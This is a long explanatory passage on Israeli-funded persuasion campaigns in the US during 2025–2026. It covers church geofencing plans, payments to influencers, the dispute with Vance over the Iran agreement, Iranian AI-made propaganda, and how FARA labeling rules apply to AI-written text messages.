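Reports put the cost at either just over $3 million or $4.1 million. Schnitger requested $3,258,961 and listed another $835,000 of extras, including a second trailer and outreach in Texas, in case Israel had more money to spend. The $4.1 million figure, which appears in DanksterIntel's *Investigations*, is the sum of the two. Schnitger's schedule of ten invoices to Havas, at $325,896 each, adds up to the lower figure, which shows that it is the agreed price.

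Israel had not paid the full price by 31 March, though the last installment had been due in December. Show Faith by Works' *Supplemental Statement* (2026) lists receipts of $2,313,791.50 by that date, about seven of the ten installments plus one small payment.

### Chris Pratt, Steph Curry and the mobile museum

A slide of possible "Celebrity Spokespeople" lists Pratt and Curry, along with the actor Jon Voight, the baseball pitcher Clayton Kershaw, the former football player Tim Tebow and several well-known pastors. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported a partly different list that included Mel Gibson and Mark Wahlberg, who aren't on the filed slide.

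The plan set aside $350,000 for endorsements and events with Christian celebrities and athletes. Pratt's representative denied any contact, and Curry's did not respond to the Journal. The accounts through March show no payment to anyone on the slide. There is no evidence that either man worked for Israel or knew about the plan. The firm seems to have abandoned the idea, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians*.

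Schnitger told the Journal in an email that the group had "since gone in a different direction" and that the budget had mainly paid for a mobile museum with custom video displays. The accounts partly support his statement.

| Part of the plan | Planned budget | Accounts to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing and follow-up advertising | $550,000 | No entry |
| Celebrity endorsements and events | $350,000 | No payment to anyone on the slide |
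| Custom trailer for the museum | $175,000 | About $350,000 to the builder |

The trailer cost about twice the planned amount, which fits Schnitger's account of money moving to the museum. The firm spent more on payroll, with entries totaling more than $500,000, although some of those employees presumably worked on the museum. Other payments included about $51,000 for a tour of Israel and $7,500 for podcast advice from a pastor who had been considered for a $50,000 job in the plan.

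These sums count each payment once, because nearly every entry in the accounts appears twice. The stated total of $3.3 million is $1 million more than the firm had received. Actual spending was probably about half the stated total, or $1.7 million, and about a fifth of that went to the trailer builder.

The museum was already in the original plan, so the "different direction" meant dropping other parts of that plan. The firm paid another $20,000 for trailer design on 9 March. The accounts don't show whether the trailer had visited any churches by then.

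### How the church geofencing would work

Schnitger promised the largest Christian geofencing campaign in US history. It would have had five steps:

1. The firm draws a digital boundary around the grounds of each major church and Christian college in the four states.
2. It identifies the phones that enter the boundary, on Sundays during worship at churches and on weekdays at colleges.
3. It shows those phones advertisements that favor Israel and criticize Hamas or the Palestinians.
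4. It continues to track the phones' owners and advertise to them after they leave.
5. The advertisements direct people to a website with pro-Israel videos and material for pastors.

The advertisements can target churches and worshippers without their agreement, so a church's appearance on the list does not show that it cooperated. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to pay US pastors a stipend to spread the word* found that pastors and congregations on the list seemed unaware of the plan. The Baptist Standard column *Concerns about Israeli government lobbying churches* objected to the plan as "involuntary" because anyone who drove onto a listed church's grounds with a phone would receive the advertisements.

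The firm counted 303 megachurches: 219 in California, 38 in Arizona, 32 in Colorado and 14 in Nevada. It put the campaign's target population at 3,899,925. The Journal's claim that geofencing could reach about 4 million people, which Ynet repeats, comes from this figure. The total includes almost 2.5 million people at 33,299 smaller evangelical churches, a number the firm calculated by assuming that each small church has 75 worshippers a week.

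In one slide, the firm promises to geofence all churches in selected areas, but the budget covers only major churches and Christian colleges. For those, the firm estimated an audience of 1,397,500 people, about a third of the number reported in the press. It planned about 47 million impressions over a year, or roughly 34 per person. At the plan's average price of $8.40 per thousand, the impressions would cost just under $400,000, which is consistent with the $450,000 budgeted for church and college geofencing.

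Schnitger estimated that far fewer people, between 117,000 and 234,000, would respond by attending an event, signing a pledge card or otherwise taking part, at a cost of $14 to $28 each. The estimate is based on a response rate of 5 to 10 percent in the main population centers, but the plan includes no evidence for that rate.

The firm probably hadn't carried out the geofencing by the end of March. The accounts list no payment for it or to Raincross, the digital marketing firm named in the plan. A $10,000 payment to a contractor called National Media Agency might have been for advertising, but the accounts don't specify its purpose. In the form's section on how the firm distributed its materials, Schnitger ticked only "Pamphlets or other publications" and left the boxes for advertising campaigns and social media empty.

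The firm appears to have had about $650,000 left, so it could still have started later, but Schnitger's July email to the Journal suggests it had given up the idea.

The firm's known output is much more modest. The U.S. Department of Justice lists several sets of its materials from March and June 2026. One set that Show Faith by Works (2026) filed on 15 June contains postcards of the Judean Desert and the Sea of Galilee with Bible verses. The postcards carry a label naming the Israeli Foreign Ministry, so readers could see who was behind them.

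Shasta Scout's *Registered Israeli foreign agent has its eye on three churches in Redding* said that geofencing might soon happen in the Californian city. The Dallas Express asked 20 Texas churches on the firm's list whether anyone had approached them, and none had replied by publication. Texas was one of the optional extras, so the firm may never have planned to contact those churches on its existing budget.

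### The Esther Project

Bridges Partners ran an influencer campaign it called the Esther Project. Israeli consultants Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi formed the company in Delaware in June 2025 and each own half. Steinberg was Israel's tourism commissioner for North America from 2014 to 2018 and has long worked with American evangelical groups. Bridges Partners' *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025) lists the Israeli government, through Havas, as the company's client. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has a plan against antisemitism called Project Esther, but it told Responsible Statecraft that the two are unconnected.

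The contract allowed for up to $900,000. The Forward's *Israel’s secret ‘Esther Project’*, a JTA report, lists scheduled payments of $60,000 at the start for recruitment and planning, $140,000 as the first five or six influencers began posting, up to $250,000 a month for fees, production and agency costs, and $50,000 for a final report. The three fixed payments leave up to $650,000 for the monthly ones.

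Responsible Statecraft's *Israel is paying influencers $7,000 per post* estimated what the influencers earned from the company's invoices to Havas, which ran from June to November and covered 14 to 18 influencers. After deducting administrative costs, the magazine calculated that $552,946 was available for influencers between June and September. It divided this by a target of 75 to 90 posts and got $6,143 to $7,372 per post.

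The division is correct, but the estimate assumes that all of the $552,946 went to influencers. The invoices don't separate their fees from production costs. The estimate also assumes that Havas paid the invoices and that the influencers made the planned number of posts. According to The Forward, Bridges received nearly $200,000 soon after it was formed, so much of the $552,946 may have been money it still expected to receive.

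There is also doubt about the number of posts. The Forward reports that each influencer was to make roughly 25 to 30 posts a month. Over three months that is 75 to 90 posts, exactly the number that Responsible Statecraft used for the whole group. If the target was for each influencer, the price per post is far lower:

| Who makes 75 to 90 posts | Total posts | Estimated price per post |
|---|---|---|
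| The whole group together | 75–90 | $6,100–$7,400 |
| Each of five or six influencers | 375–540 | $1,000–$1,500 |
| Each of 14 to 18 influencers | 1,050–1,620 | $340–$530 |

The middle row allows for the contract's gradual start, when only a few influencers joined at a time. The first row would require just four to six posts from each influencer in three months, which is possible if they were elaborate sponsored videos. The $7,000 figure is therefore close to the highest plausible estimate, not a known rate. Estimating pay per person avoids having to count posts. If the full $552,946 went to 14 to 18 influencers, each would have received $31,000 to $39,000 on average.

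The influencers' names are still unknown. Responsible Statecraft's *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?* found that Steinberg was the only person registered under the contract. The magazine also searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the disclosure label with the company's name and found nothing, so the influencers may have posted without the label or not posted at all. Its later article, *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US*, reported that the group had been posting for five months and that none of its members appeared to have acknowledged working for Israel. But the planned start date is weak evidence that they were posting.

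The American Conservative's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content* found that one of Bridges's early payments was a $7,880 consulting fee to the company that manages content for Matt Brown, an evangelist with a million Facebook followers. Brown had supported Israel publicly for years, and the magazine could not establish what the fee was for. Bridges also paid Candor Marketing, a South Carolina company, $2,000 as a "pre-payment for future content generation". This is the clearest sign among the early payments that Bridges was buying content, but the entry doesn't list any posts or the account that would publish them.

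### Netanyahu's meetings with influencers

Netanyahu himself met a group of influencers in New York on 26 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. When one asked how to win back support for Israel, he replied, "We have to fight back. How do we fight back? Our influencers." The Forward took the meeting as evidence that the Esther Project was under way.

Netanyahu's phrase "our influencers" is weak evidence that Israel paid the people at the meeting, because he could have meant influencers who support Israel. A group called Generation Zion arranged the meeting, and no published document shows that Bridges paid anyone who attended. The guests included Lizzy Savetsky, a fashion influencer who had already become a prominent supporter of Israel, and Zach Sage Fox, who was already known for his pro-Israel videos.

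Ynet reported that Netanyahu met conservative influencers on at least two recent visits to the United States. He told "60 Minutes" in May 2026 that the fall in American support for Israel "correlates almost 100%" with the growth of social media. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk had warned him a year earlier that Israel was "losing the information war". Kirk wanted Israel to promote younger Jewish voices and send freed hostages on speaking tours of the United States.

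Israel also pays for trips. The Foreign Ministry gave Israel365, an organization that builds ties between Orthodox Jews in Israel and American evangelicals, an $86,000 contract that helped fund a visit by pro-Trump influencers in August 2025. One of them, Lance Johnston, said afterward that his views had changed and that he was now "fine with sending them weapons". The funding doesn't show that Israel paid Johnston for the remark, since a free trip may persuade people without any agreement about what they will say.

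### Payments to influencers' companies

The Journal found similar gaps in the records of smaller payments. Stefanie and Caleb Rouse are evangelical influencers who post about marriage and prayer. One of Israel's contractors paid their company $4,500 in 2025 for "strategic marketing promotion". That could mean paid posts, advice or introductions to other influencers. The documents don't mention payment for posts, and the Rouses didn't respond to the Journal.

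Parscale invests in Influentable, a company that pays influencers for posts. He told the Journal that he had not hired influencers for Israel.

Most of the recipients and audiences described so far are conservative, but Israel has also tried to reach the American left, where the war in Gaza has divided Democrats over whether to keep supporting Israel. Yoav Davis's Instagram page, Jews of NY, has 193,000 followers. His marketing company has an Israeli contract that covers calls with an "influencer management team" and "contract talent management". Those terms suggest Israel is paying the company at least partly to recruit or manage other influencers, so the contract's value can't be treated solely as a fee for Davis's own posts.

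In June 2026 Davis attended the Jerusalem Pride parade and told his followers that Israel was "undoubtedly the safest place in the Middle East for LGBTQ people", an argument aimed at liberal Americans. He has a financial tie to the Israeli government and doesn't disclose whether Israel paid for his posts or travel. He didn't answer the Journal's questions. The contract gives viewers a reason to want that information, but it doesn't show that Israel paid for the video.

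Israel had earlier hired SKDKnickerbocker, a firm with Democratic links, to publicize the story of the Bibas family, whose mother and two young sons died as hostages of Hamas. The Forward reports that the firm decided in September 2025 to end the contract early, after Sludge drew attention to it.

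## Reactions in Washington, Tehran and Israel

Few records show Israel paying American influencers, but Vice President JD Vance and Israel's government clashed over such payments in July 2026. Time magazine reported on 13 July that US officials suspected Parscale's campaign of working against President Trump's agreement with Iran. Two days later, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Vance treated the suspicion as fact. Iran's foreign minister cited Time's article on 17 July, the day before the Journal published its investigation.

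### The war and the agreement with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Clock Tower X's websites defended the strikes from the first days. Sludge found that the sites presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979. At this stage, the campaign supported Trump's own policy.

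Trump then turned to diplomacy. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and Vance helped lead talks with Iran. On 17 June the two governments reached an interim agreement, a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war while talks continued.

The agreement's many critics objected mainly that it did not curb Iran's missile program, gave no clear path to dismantling its nuclear facilities, and constrained Israel (Reuters, 2026). According to C-SPAN, the Republican senator Roger Wicker attacked a $300 billion fund for Iran's reconstruction and called it an "error" to lift sanctions in return for Iran's "mere agreement to negotiate for another 60 days". Vance later said that the $300 billion was not American aid and that lifting sanctions would simply let Gulf states trade with Iran and invest there.

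Some Israeli coverage presented the agreement as a "catastrophic capitulation", a description discussed in On the Media's *J.D. Vance*. Members of the Israeli government also criticized the agreement, and Vance rebuked them at the White House on 18 June. AP (2026) reported that he called Israel deeply isolated and accused its leaders of failing to appreciate American support.

The arguments against the agreement were therefore easy to find, and an influencer could have repeated them without receiving a script or any money.

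### What Time reported

According to an account of Time's article in Ynetnews, Ynet's English site, a senior US official monitoring online reaction to the agreement noticed that several pro-Trump influencers had posted nearly identical messages against it. The official concluded that the posts looked coordinated and not entirely spontaneous.

Three people familiar with Parscale's campaign also told Time that it used private group chats to give conservative influencers suggested wording for posts on X, Instagram and TikTok. The influencers earned money based on the impressions and engagement (such as likes and comments) that their posts attracted.

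A senior US intelligence official told Time that a foreign country was paying American influencers who then tried to change the views of the president or people around him. Another intelligence official said the case was unusual because the target was Trump's own political base.

Time named one influencer, Eyal Yakoby, who is active on X. Yakoby said he had received money to combat antisemitism online but never to promote a view he didn't already hold. He called the arrangement "more like a collaboration" than representation by an agency.

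Parscale told Time that he had never taken part in "any effort to undermine President Trump", including over his agreement with Iran. He blamed anonymous officials for making him "the bogeyman". He acknowledged that one goal of his campaign was to keep young conservatives on Israel's side, but said that many of them had supported Israel long before the campaign, and that paying them to say so would be like paying "the sun to rise".

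Yakoby and Parscale make a fair point about sincerity, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because money can lead people to post more often, or to use a client's timing and wording, even when they believe everything they post.

### How strong the evidence is

The parts of Time's report have very different levels of support.

| Claim | Evidence | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel hired Parscale's firm to reach young conservatives | FARA filings, a Foreign Ministry official and Parscale himself | Already well established |
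| Conservative influencers received suggested wording and pay tied to reach | Three unnamed people; Yakoby confirms that he received money | Messages from the chats and records of payments |
| Pro-Trump influencers posted near-identical attacks on the agreement | One unnamed US official | Copies of the posts, with their times |
| Parscale's network organized those attacks | An unnamed Trump official's suspicion, which Parscale denies | Messages about the agreement from the chats |
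| Someone in Israel's government asked for the attacks | Vance's statement on Rogan's podcast | Instructions to Parscale or his firm |

The description of the chats and the observation about the posts came from different people. The two are connected only if the chats were used to distribute wording about the Iran agreement. They may have been, but the accounts in Ynetnews and Common Dreams quote no such message, and Yakoby's own paid work concerned antisemitism.

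Near-identical posts suggest a common source, which could have been Parscale, another organization that opposed the agreement, or a popular post that others copied.

The accounts of the three people familiar with the campaign are stronger evidence than a single account would be, provided each person learned about the chats independently. The US officials had a political interest in the story, because opposition from Trump's supporters looks less serious if someone paid for it.

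Raw Story's *'The irony'* (2026) reported on 6 July, a week before Time's article, that Alex Bruesewitz, a social media strategist for Trump, thought the right-wing reaction to the agreement looked manufactured. His view adds little independent support for the officials' suspicion, since he was looking at the same public argument as they were.

Clock Tower X's filings don't show whether Parscale attacked the agreement. The firm's email of 22 April about strength against Iran, *NEW VIDEO DROPPED* (2026), went out two weeks after the ceasefire began but didn't mention negotiations. It shows that the campaign kept promoting a hard line on Iran during the ceasefire, which is compatible with Parscale's denial.

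The timing of the firm's pay rise also suggests a link to Iran. The higher rate applied from April, the month of the ceasefire, and Parscale signed the new order 12 days before the agreement. But Israel's growing worldwide publicity budget could explain the increase instead.

It is also unclear whose money the influencers received. According to Israel National News, Parscale denied using money from the Israeli contract to pay them. His denial and Yakoby's account could both be true if another company or a private donor paid Yakoby. Parscale has said his effort against antisemitism began three years ago, well before Israel hired him, so it may have had other backers. If those backers paid the influencers, Time's sources could be right about the chats and payments even if Vance was wrong to call the money Israeli.

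### Vance's accusation

On Rogan's podcast, Vance recommended Time's article without naming Parscale. He said it named people who had "quite literally been paid" by a veteran of Trump's campaigns, with money from "certain elements within the Israeli government". He said they were "attacking me viciously" for pursuing the president's own objective in the negotiations. He said "well, go to hell" in response to what he called a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the agreement.

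When Rogan asked how these people were attacking him, Vance mentioned social media posts and leaks to reporters. He said critics had accused him of being influenced by Qatar and of taking orders from the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson.

Vance also qualified his remarks in the interview, as The Jerusalem Post reported at length. He said that many countries try to influence the United States and that he didn't mind Israeli officials criticizing the agreement. He spoke warmly of Israel's ambassador and said he hoped that his friends in the Israeli government had no part in the campaign. Jewish Insider's *Vance alleges Israeli influence campaigns ‘manipulating’ American opinion on Iran war* (2026) quotes him as saying that he objected to influence campaigns that "actually affect American political judgment".

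Vance claimed more than Time's article had reported, as Israel National News noted in comparing the two. Time's sources described a system for paying influencers, and some officials suspected it was behind the posts on Iran. Vance said the people attacking him were on the payroll. He may have seen intelligence that Time could not publish, and he said he knew "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that people in Israel's government wanted the war to continue. But the evidence of payments he gave Rogan was Time's article.

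His claim that some Israeli officials wanted to turn Americans against the agreement is easier to accept, because members of Israel's government had openly criticized the agreement a month earlier. But their opposition doesn't show that they paid anyone to attack Vance.

Many of Vance's critics had older reasons for opposing him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some Republicans had intensely criticized his foreign policy on and off since Trump's second term began in January 2025, eight months before Israel hired Parscale. The attacks first peaked in autumn 2025, when pro-Israel activists and others portrayed him as antisemitic for sympathizing with skeptics of the US relationship with Israel.

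In late March, Vance's advisers already thought that some people in Israel were trying to undermine him, perhaps because they saw him as not hawkish enough, according to Axios' *Vance's greatest challenge* (2026). Israeli officials denied it.

Parscale answered Vance the next day in a statement to the Washington Examiner. He called the claims false and said there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration. He said everything he had made and done was in his FARA filings. Vance's office declined to comment.

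The phrase "a single shred" overstates the lack of evidence. Three people had described paid influencers and a US official had pointed to similar posts, although nobody had published proof. Parscale's appeal to the filings is less persuasive, because they are the firm's own account of its work and might not include a private chat or a payment through another company.

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who opposes aid to Israel, thought Vance was getting "a taste of what I got". He told the Examiner that Israel pays influencers to go after anyone who threatens its interests, and mentioned a multimillion-dollar online campaign against him. The Examiner describes his opponents as pro-Israel groups. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* says that Israel's influence in Washington traditionally came from organizations of American citizens, such as the American Israel Public Affairs Committee,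 but that the Israeli government now also pays for campaigns directly. Spending by American groups against Massie would therefore not be evidence that Israel paid for attacks on Vance.

Pro-Israel conservatives, including the podcaster Ben Shapiro, objected to the interview. An opinion article in Fair Observer accused Vance of blaming Israel for problems with an agreement he had oversold. It pointed out that Iranian hardliners had fired on ships during the negotiations and that hawks in his own party had never wanted a deal. Both are good reasons to doubt that an influence campaign was the main threat to the agreement, though one could still have existed.

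### Araghchi's post

On 16 July Trump gave a speech accusing China of trying to meddle in US elections. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, responded on social media the next day, citing Time's article about Parscale. He asked why Americans weren't hearing about Israel's campaign to "bamboozle the US administration into an unwinnable war of choice". He wrote that Israel was "using US taxpayer dollars to silence any US critics" and predicted that it would "all soon unravel". Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, published his words in English.

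Israel's campaign was extensive, but Time's article does not show that it led the United States into the war. The article covered efforts to keep young conservatives on Israel's side and posts attacking an agreement that the two governments reached more than three months after the bombing began. Clock Tower X's known articles on the war were also published after the first strikes.

There is better evidence that Israeli leaders influenced the decision in private. Axios' *Netanyahu confronts Vance over his criticism of Israeli government* (2026) describes a tense phone call in March in which Vance told Netanyahu that several of his predictions had been far too optimistic. Netanyahu had raised the prospect of a popular uprising toppling Iran's regime. This direct lobbying between governments didn't require Parscale's firm. Vance told Rogan that he was in the room for the decisions and that Trump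 made up his own mind, although a vice president has reason to defend the president's independence.

The reporting doesn't directly support the claim about taxpayers' money. The money for Parscale's contract probably comes from Israel's public diplomacy budget. One could argue that American taxpayers fund the campaign indirectly, because the United States gives Israel billions of dollars a year in military aid, which leaves Israel with more of its own money for other purposes. But the same reasoning applies to anything Israel buys, so it doesn't show that American aid funded this campaign in particular.

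The known contracts cover advertising, websites, text messages and other publicity, and none pays anyone to silence critics. Vance and Massie both complained of attacks from influencers, which might discourage other politicians from speaking, but neither man stopped criticizing Israel's government.

Araghchi's government was at war with Israel and stood to benefit if Americans blamed Israel for the war. It also runs its own influence campaigns. PolitiFact reports that the state-controlled Tehran Times shared an AI-generated image of an American radar in Qatar supposedly destroyed in an Iranian strike. Meta has removed an Iran-linked influence operation.

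Some of Iran's material comes openly from its government. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* describes AI-made images from Iranian networks, including the country's embassies, that often show Trump and Netanyahu taking orders from the devil. Many posts also refer to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The posts follow American political arguments closely and quickly, much as Clock Tower X's email used the language of "America First".

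Other accounts pretend to be American. Lachter (2026), in *Iran-linked influence campaign pushes anti-Israel messaging disguised as US voices*, describes an analysis for Fox News of posts from the first days of the war. It found foreign-based accounts repeating that the attack was a "betrayal of MAGA" and carried out "on behalf of Israel". As with Time's report, caution is needed because many Americans held those opinions, and an account's location doesn't by itself show who directs it.

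### Coverage in Israel

The Israeli press covered Time's article and the Journal's investigation within a week of each other. Reports on Time's article focused on Iran and the quarrel with Trump's administration, while those on the Journal's investigation focused more on AI and money.

Israel hired Parscale in September 2025, more than five months before the war and nine months before the agreement with Iran, so changing public opinion about the agreement cannot have been the original purpose. The headline of Ynet's *מנהל הקמפיין של טראמפ* (2026), its Hebrew report on Time's article, nevertheless describes him as the man Israel hired to do that. The text of Ynetnews's English account is more careful, saying that US officials were concerned the campaign "may also have influenced" the debate.

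Ynet led its coverage of Vance's interview with his statement that Epstein had connections to the highest levels of Israeli intelligence, followed by the accusation about influencers. For Israeli readers, the Parscale affair was therefore part of a wider story about the vice president's attitude to their country.

The Journal's article appeared on a Saturday, and the business newspaper Globes published a Hebrew translation the next day. The Globes headline called the campaign a $50 million Israeli "experiment" in changing American opinion. Walla's *משפיעני רשת ומניפולציות ב-AI* (2026), published the same day, used a harsher word for the AI work, "manipulations". Its summary listed the text messages, the websites and the recruitment of influencers.

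Ynet opened its report with the messages from "Emma", "Sarah" and "John", and CTech, Calcalist's English site, also emphasized AI. The Jerusalem Post began with the money and the number of firms, then compared them with Israel's poor standing in American polls. These reports relied mainly on the Journal and Time, so a claim's appearance in several Israeli outlets doesn't mean that several newsrooms had confirmed it.

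The sharpest Israeli criticism came from an official familiar with the contract, who told Time anonymously, "We are pissed at Brad Parscale." The official said Israel had paid him "lots of money" to improve matters, but "things have only gotten worse." The summary of Ynet's Hebrew report also mentioned the anger in Jerusalem.

In the quotations that Ynetnews gives, the official complains about results but does not object to paying influencers or accuse Parscale of departing from his instructions. The complaint is hard to reconcile with Israel's decision only weeks earlier to pay Parscale's firm three times the original monthly rate. Either those who approved the money did not share the official's view, or opinion within the government changed quickly. The official may also have wanted to blame Parscale for a decline in support that had other causes, including the wars in Gaza and Iran.

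American and Israeli officials were both unhappy with the campaign. The Americans feared it was turning Trump's supporters against his policy, while the Israeli official thought it had achieved nothing. Both could be right, because a burst of hostile posts can alarm the White House without changing many people's opinions.

### The case for the campaign

Parscale has defended the campaign as a response to hatred of Jews and to false information from Iran. He told the Washington Examiner that he began his effort because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred, not because of any government agenda". He said he aimed to strengthen relationships. Those may well have been his motives, but the work was paid work for a government and had its own aims. A Foreign Ministry official told Time that one of them was to keep young conservatives from abandoning Israel.

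The argument about Iran has a sound factual basis, because Iranian state media did spread fabricated images. A government targeted by such material has a legitimate reason to reply. But the reply has to be accurate, and a faked picture of an event doesn't always mean the event didn't happen. Some of Iran's AI-made images illustrated real deaths. The researcher Mahsa Alimardani told PolitiFact that exposing those fakes had given "ammunition" to people who denied that the bombing had happened.

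Clock Tower X's websites have also portrayed some of Israel's American opponents as part of a foreign campaign, for example in the articles linking antiwar protesters to Chinese funding. But much of the firm's material, such as Allyvia's pages on the benefits of the alliance, is not a response to any particular falsehood or foreign campaign.

Israel also regards itself as a target. The State Comptroller's special report of July 2026, *ההתמודדות הלאומית עם השפעה זרה במרחב הדיגיטלי* (2026), examined gaps in the government's response to foreign influence online, including in monitoring, removing content, and teaching the public to judge what it reads. The audit supports the argument that Israel faces hostile campaigns. It also shows that Israel treats covert foreign persuasion of its own citizens as a national problem, which makes it harder to defend texts that concealed Israel's role from Americans.

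Iran's conduct could justify a public reply under Israel's name. It doesn't explain why "Friends for Peace" needed to hide who was replying.

### After July

Axios reported on 30 July that Netanyahu had confronted Vance over Vance's criticism of the Israeli government. *Vance reaches out to Jewish Republicans in Vegas speech* (Axios, 2026), published on 1 September, says Vance was trying to improve relations with pro-Israel members of his party and that the agreement with Iran "quickly fell apart".

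Israel continued to pay for persuasion in the United States after the complaints from Washington and Jerusalem. The Hanover Institute and IsraelFact websites both appeared afterward, and Starboard registered for its own Israeli campaign in October.

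## What US law requires to be disclosed

Parscale answered Vance by pointing to his FARA filings with the Justice Department, but the law also requires registered agents to label the materials they send out. Most of the texts that Responsible Statecraft collected had no label, and many of them probably needed one. The Justice Department has done little to enforce the labeling rule, and the other laws that might have required "John" to identify himself mostly don't apply.

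### Registering, filing and labeling

Clock Tower X has met FARA's best-known requirement, registration. But the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* lists a provision headed "Filing not deemed compliance", under which having a registration statement on file does not by itself amount to full compliance.

Section 614 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023), requires an agent to send the Justice Department copies of informational materials within 48 hours of starting to distribute them. This applies to anything in print, and to anything else the agent expects or intends to circulate among two or more people. The public can inspect the copies.

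The same section makes it unlawful to send such materials without "placing in" them a conspicuous statement that the agent is distributing them for the foreign principal and that the department has more information on file. This also applies to an agent who causes someone else to send the materials, so Clock Tower X couldn't avoid the duty by having SparkFire send the texts.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, materials must be marked conspicuously "at their beginning" to count as labeled. Films also need an opening statement, according to FindLaw's *Labeling informational materials*.

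Some of Clock Tower X's labeled material may still fall short of these rules. Responsible Statecraft found the label at the end of the first Allies for Peace video, where only people who finish watching would see it. The firm's websites have the label at the foot of the page. The copies it filed also have a label near the top, but the firm may have added that one for the filing.

The dates on those copies also leave it unclear whether the firm met the 48-hour deadline. The department received the firm's 22 April email on 29 May, 37 days after it was sent. On the same day it received an Innovascope article dated 10 May. Someone had printed the email the morning after it was sent, within the deadline, so the firm may have filed it promptly and then again in May. If the May filing was the first, it was more than a month late.

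### "Hi, this is John with Friends for Peace"

FARA required a label on this opening text to Jessica, which asked for her views on Israel, only if the text was "informational material". The law doesn't define that term. Congress introduced it in 1995 to replace "political propaganda", and deleted the old definition without writing a new one.

Read alone, the message looks like a pollster's introduction. It makes no claim about Israel, and someone who only collects opinions isn't distributing information.

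The argument for a label rests on the message's purpose. In January 2025 the department proposed a rule that would define informational materials for the first time (Federal Register, 2025). The definition would cover anything the sender intends, or has reason to believe, will "in any way" influence the American public on US policy or on a foreign government's interests. John's text opened a conversation in which the sender would argue for Israel, so the question was part of the persuasion.

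That definition is not yet in force, and another part of the proposal gives Clock Tower X a possible defense. Agents who ask a government official for information or advice must disclose that they are agents. The department wrote that they can currently schedule the meeting without naming their foreign client until they make the request in person. It called this a "gap" and proposed to require disclosure in scheduling messages too. It didn't propose an equivalent rule for messages inviting members of the public to talk. The firm could argue that John was only arranging a conversation, and that the law doesn't yet cover such messages.

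The defense is much weaker for the messages that followed. The sender defended the alliance and dismissed reports from Gaza, plainly to influence Jessica's view of Israel. Those texts would count as informational material on almost any reading of the term.

### Whether a label on the website is enough

Several senders gave people a link to Allyvia, which does have a label. Clock Tower X could argue that the text and the web page are one communication, and that anyone who wanted to know who was behind it could click the link.

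The law's wording goes against this argument, because it requires the statement to be in the materials themselves. The argument also fails for people who never received a link. John's first text didn't include one, and anyone who stopped replying after a few questions would have had no label to find.

The labeling rule was written with pamphlets in mind and is hard to apply to short messages. Several people who commented on the department's plans opposed a label on every digital message, saying it would keep agents off platforms with little space. As a compromise, where the full statement doesn't fit, the department would let an agent put an image of it in the post, with the word "FARA", the agent's registration number and a link to its filings. Each post would still need a visible notice, so an unmarked link to a labeled website would not be enough.

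One commenter preferred a full statement on the sender's account or profile and a small mark on each message. That might work on Instagram, but a phone number has no profile page.

John's opening message and Clock Tower X's full label would have fit in two texts, so space was a minor problem for Friends for Peace.

It is less clear how often a long conversation would need the label. Every text that argues for Israel needs its own if each text is a separate item, but one label at the start would be enough if the whole exchange is a single item. The proposed rule doesn't settle this. It counts a "telephonic message" as a broadcast, which would need the statement at the beginning and the end, but its detailed instructions concern sound and video.

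### Conversations written for one person

The labeling requirement applies however many people receive the material, as the department confirmed in its 2025 proposal. The phrase "two or more persons" appears only in the filing rule. An AI-written reply meant only for Jessica therefore needed a label, just as a mass mailing would.

The filing requirement is harder to apply. The opening text presumably went to many people in similar words, so the 48-hour rule covers it if it is informational material. But a language model's replies may differ for every recipient, so Clock Tower X could argue that it never sent the same reply to more than one person and therefore had no replies to file.

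The best response is that the firm circulated the same arguments and links in different words. The law covers material in any form "reasonably adapted" to wider circulation, and a message that software rewords for each recipient fits that description fairly well. But no court appears to have decided the point, and it isn't obvious what the firm would file. Copies of every conversation would be the fullest record, but they would put private remarks by people like Jessica into a public database. The instructions given to the model would be more useful to researchers, but the firm doesn't send those to the public, so the law doesn't clearly cover them.

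Anyone can look up a leaflet that a foreign agent sends to a million homes, but if the firm's reading is right, the agent could hold as many conversations and leave almost nothing in the public files. Responsible Statecraft had to infer who was behind the texts, which suggests that its reporters had found no copy of them in those files.

### The arguments about compliance

A lawyer who specializes in FARA told Responsible Statecraft, on condition of anonymity, that if Clock Tower X was behind the messages, the disclosure statement should appear in the texts. The public "has a right to know who is contacting them", the lawyer said. If the Justice Department acted, it would most likely send a letter of inquiry asking the firm to comply.

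Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his filings showed a commitment to "transparency and compliance with the law", but he was answering questions about the websites, not the texts. The paper considered his and Israel's work fairly open by the standards of foreign agents, some of whom never register. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, was more critical, telling the paper that Israel was using "every means possible" to shape US policy, including secretive work with influencers.

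Clock Tower X's best defense is that it did not hide its relationship with Israel from the government. It registered, filed its contracts and labeled its websites and emails. Criminal penalties under FARA apply only to willful violations, meaning that the person knew the law prohibited the conduct, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). That would be difficult to prove for an unlabeled text message because the regulations don't mention texts and the Justice Department has been promising clearer rules for years.

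The case against the firm is that FARA is meant to inform the audience as well as the government. A statement in a Justice Department database did not help recipients who couldn't tell who was texting them, and the firm's emails show that it knew how to write the label. The case is strong for any message that argued for Israel but weaker for the opening question. A willful violation would be hard to prove for either.

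A labeling offense carries a maximum of six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to Saul Ewing, compared with five years and $250,000 for more serious violations. The Justice Department can also ask a court for an injunction. Recipients of the texts cannot sue under FARA.

### Enforcement since February 2025

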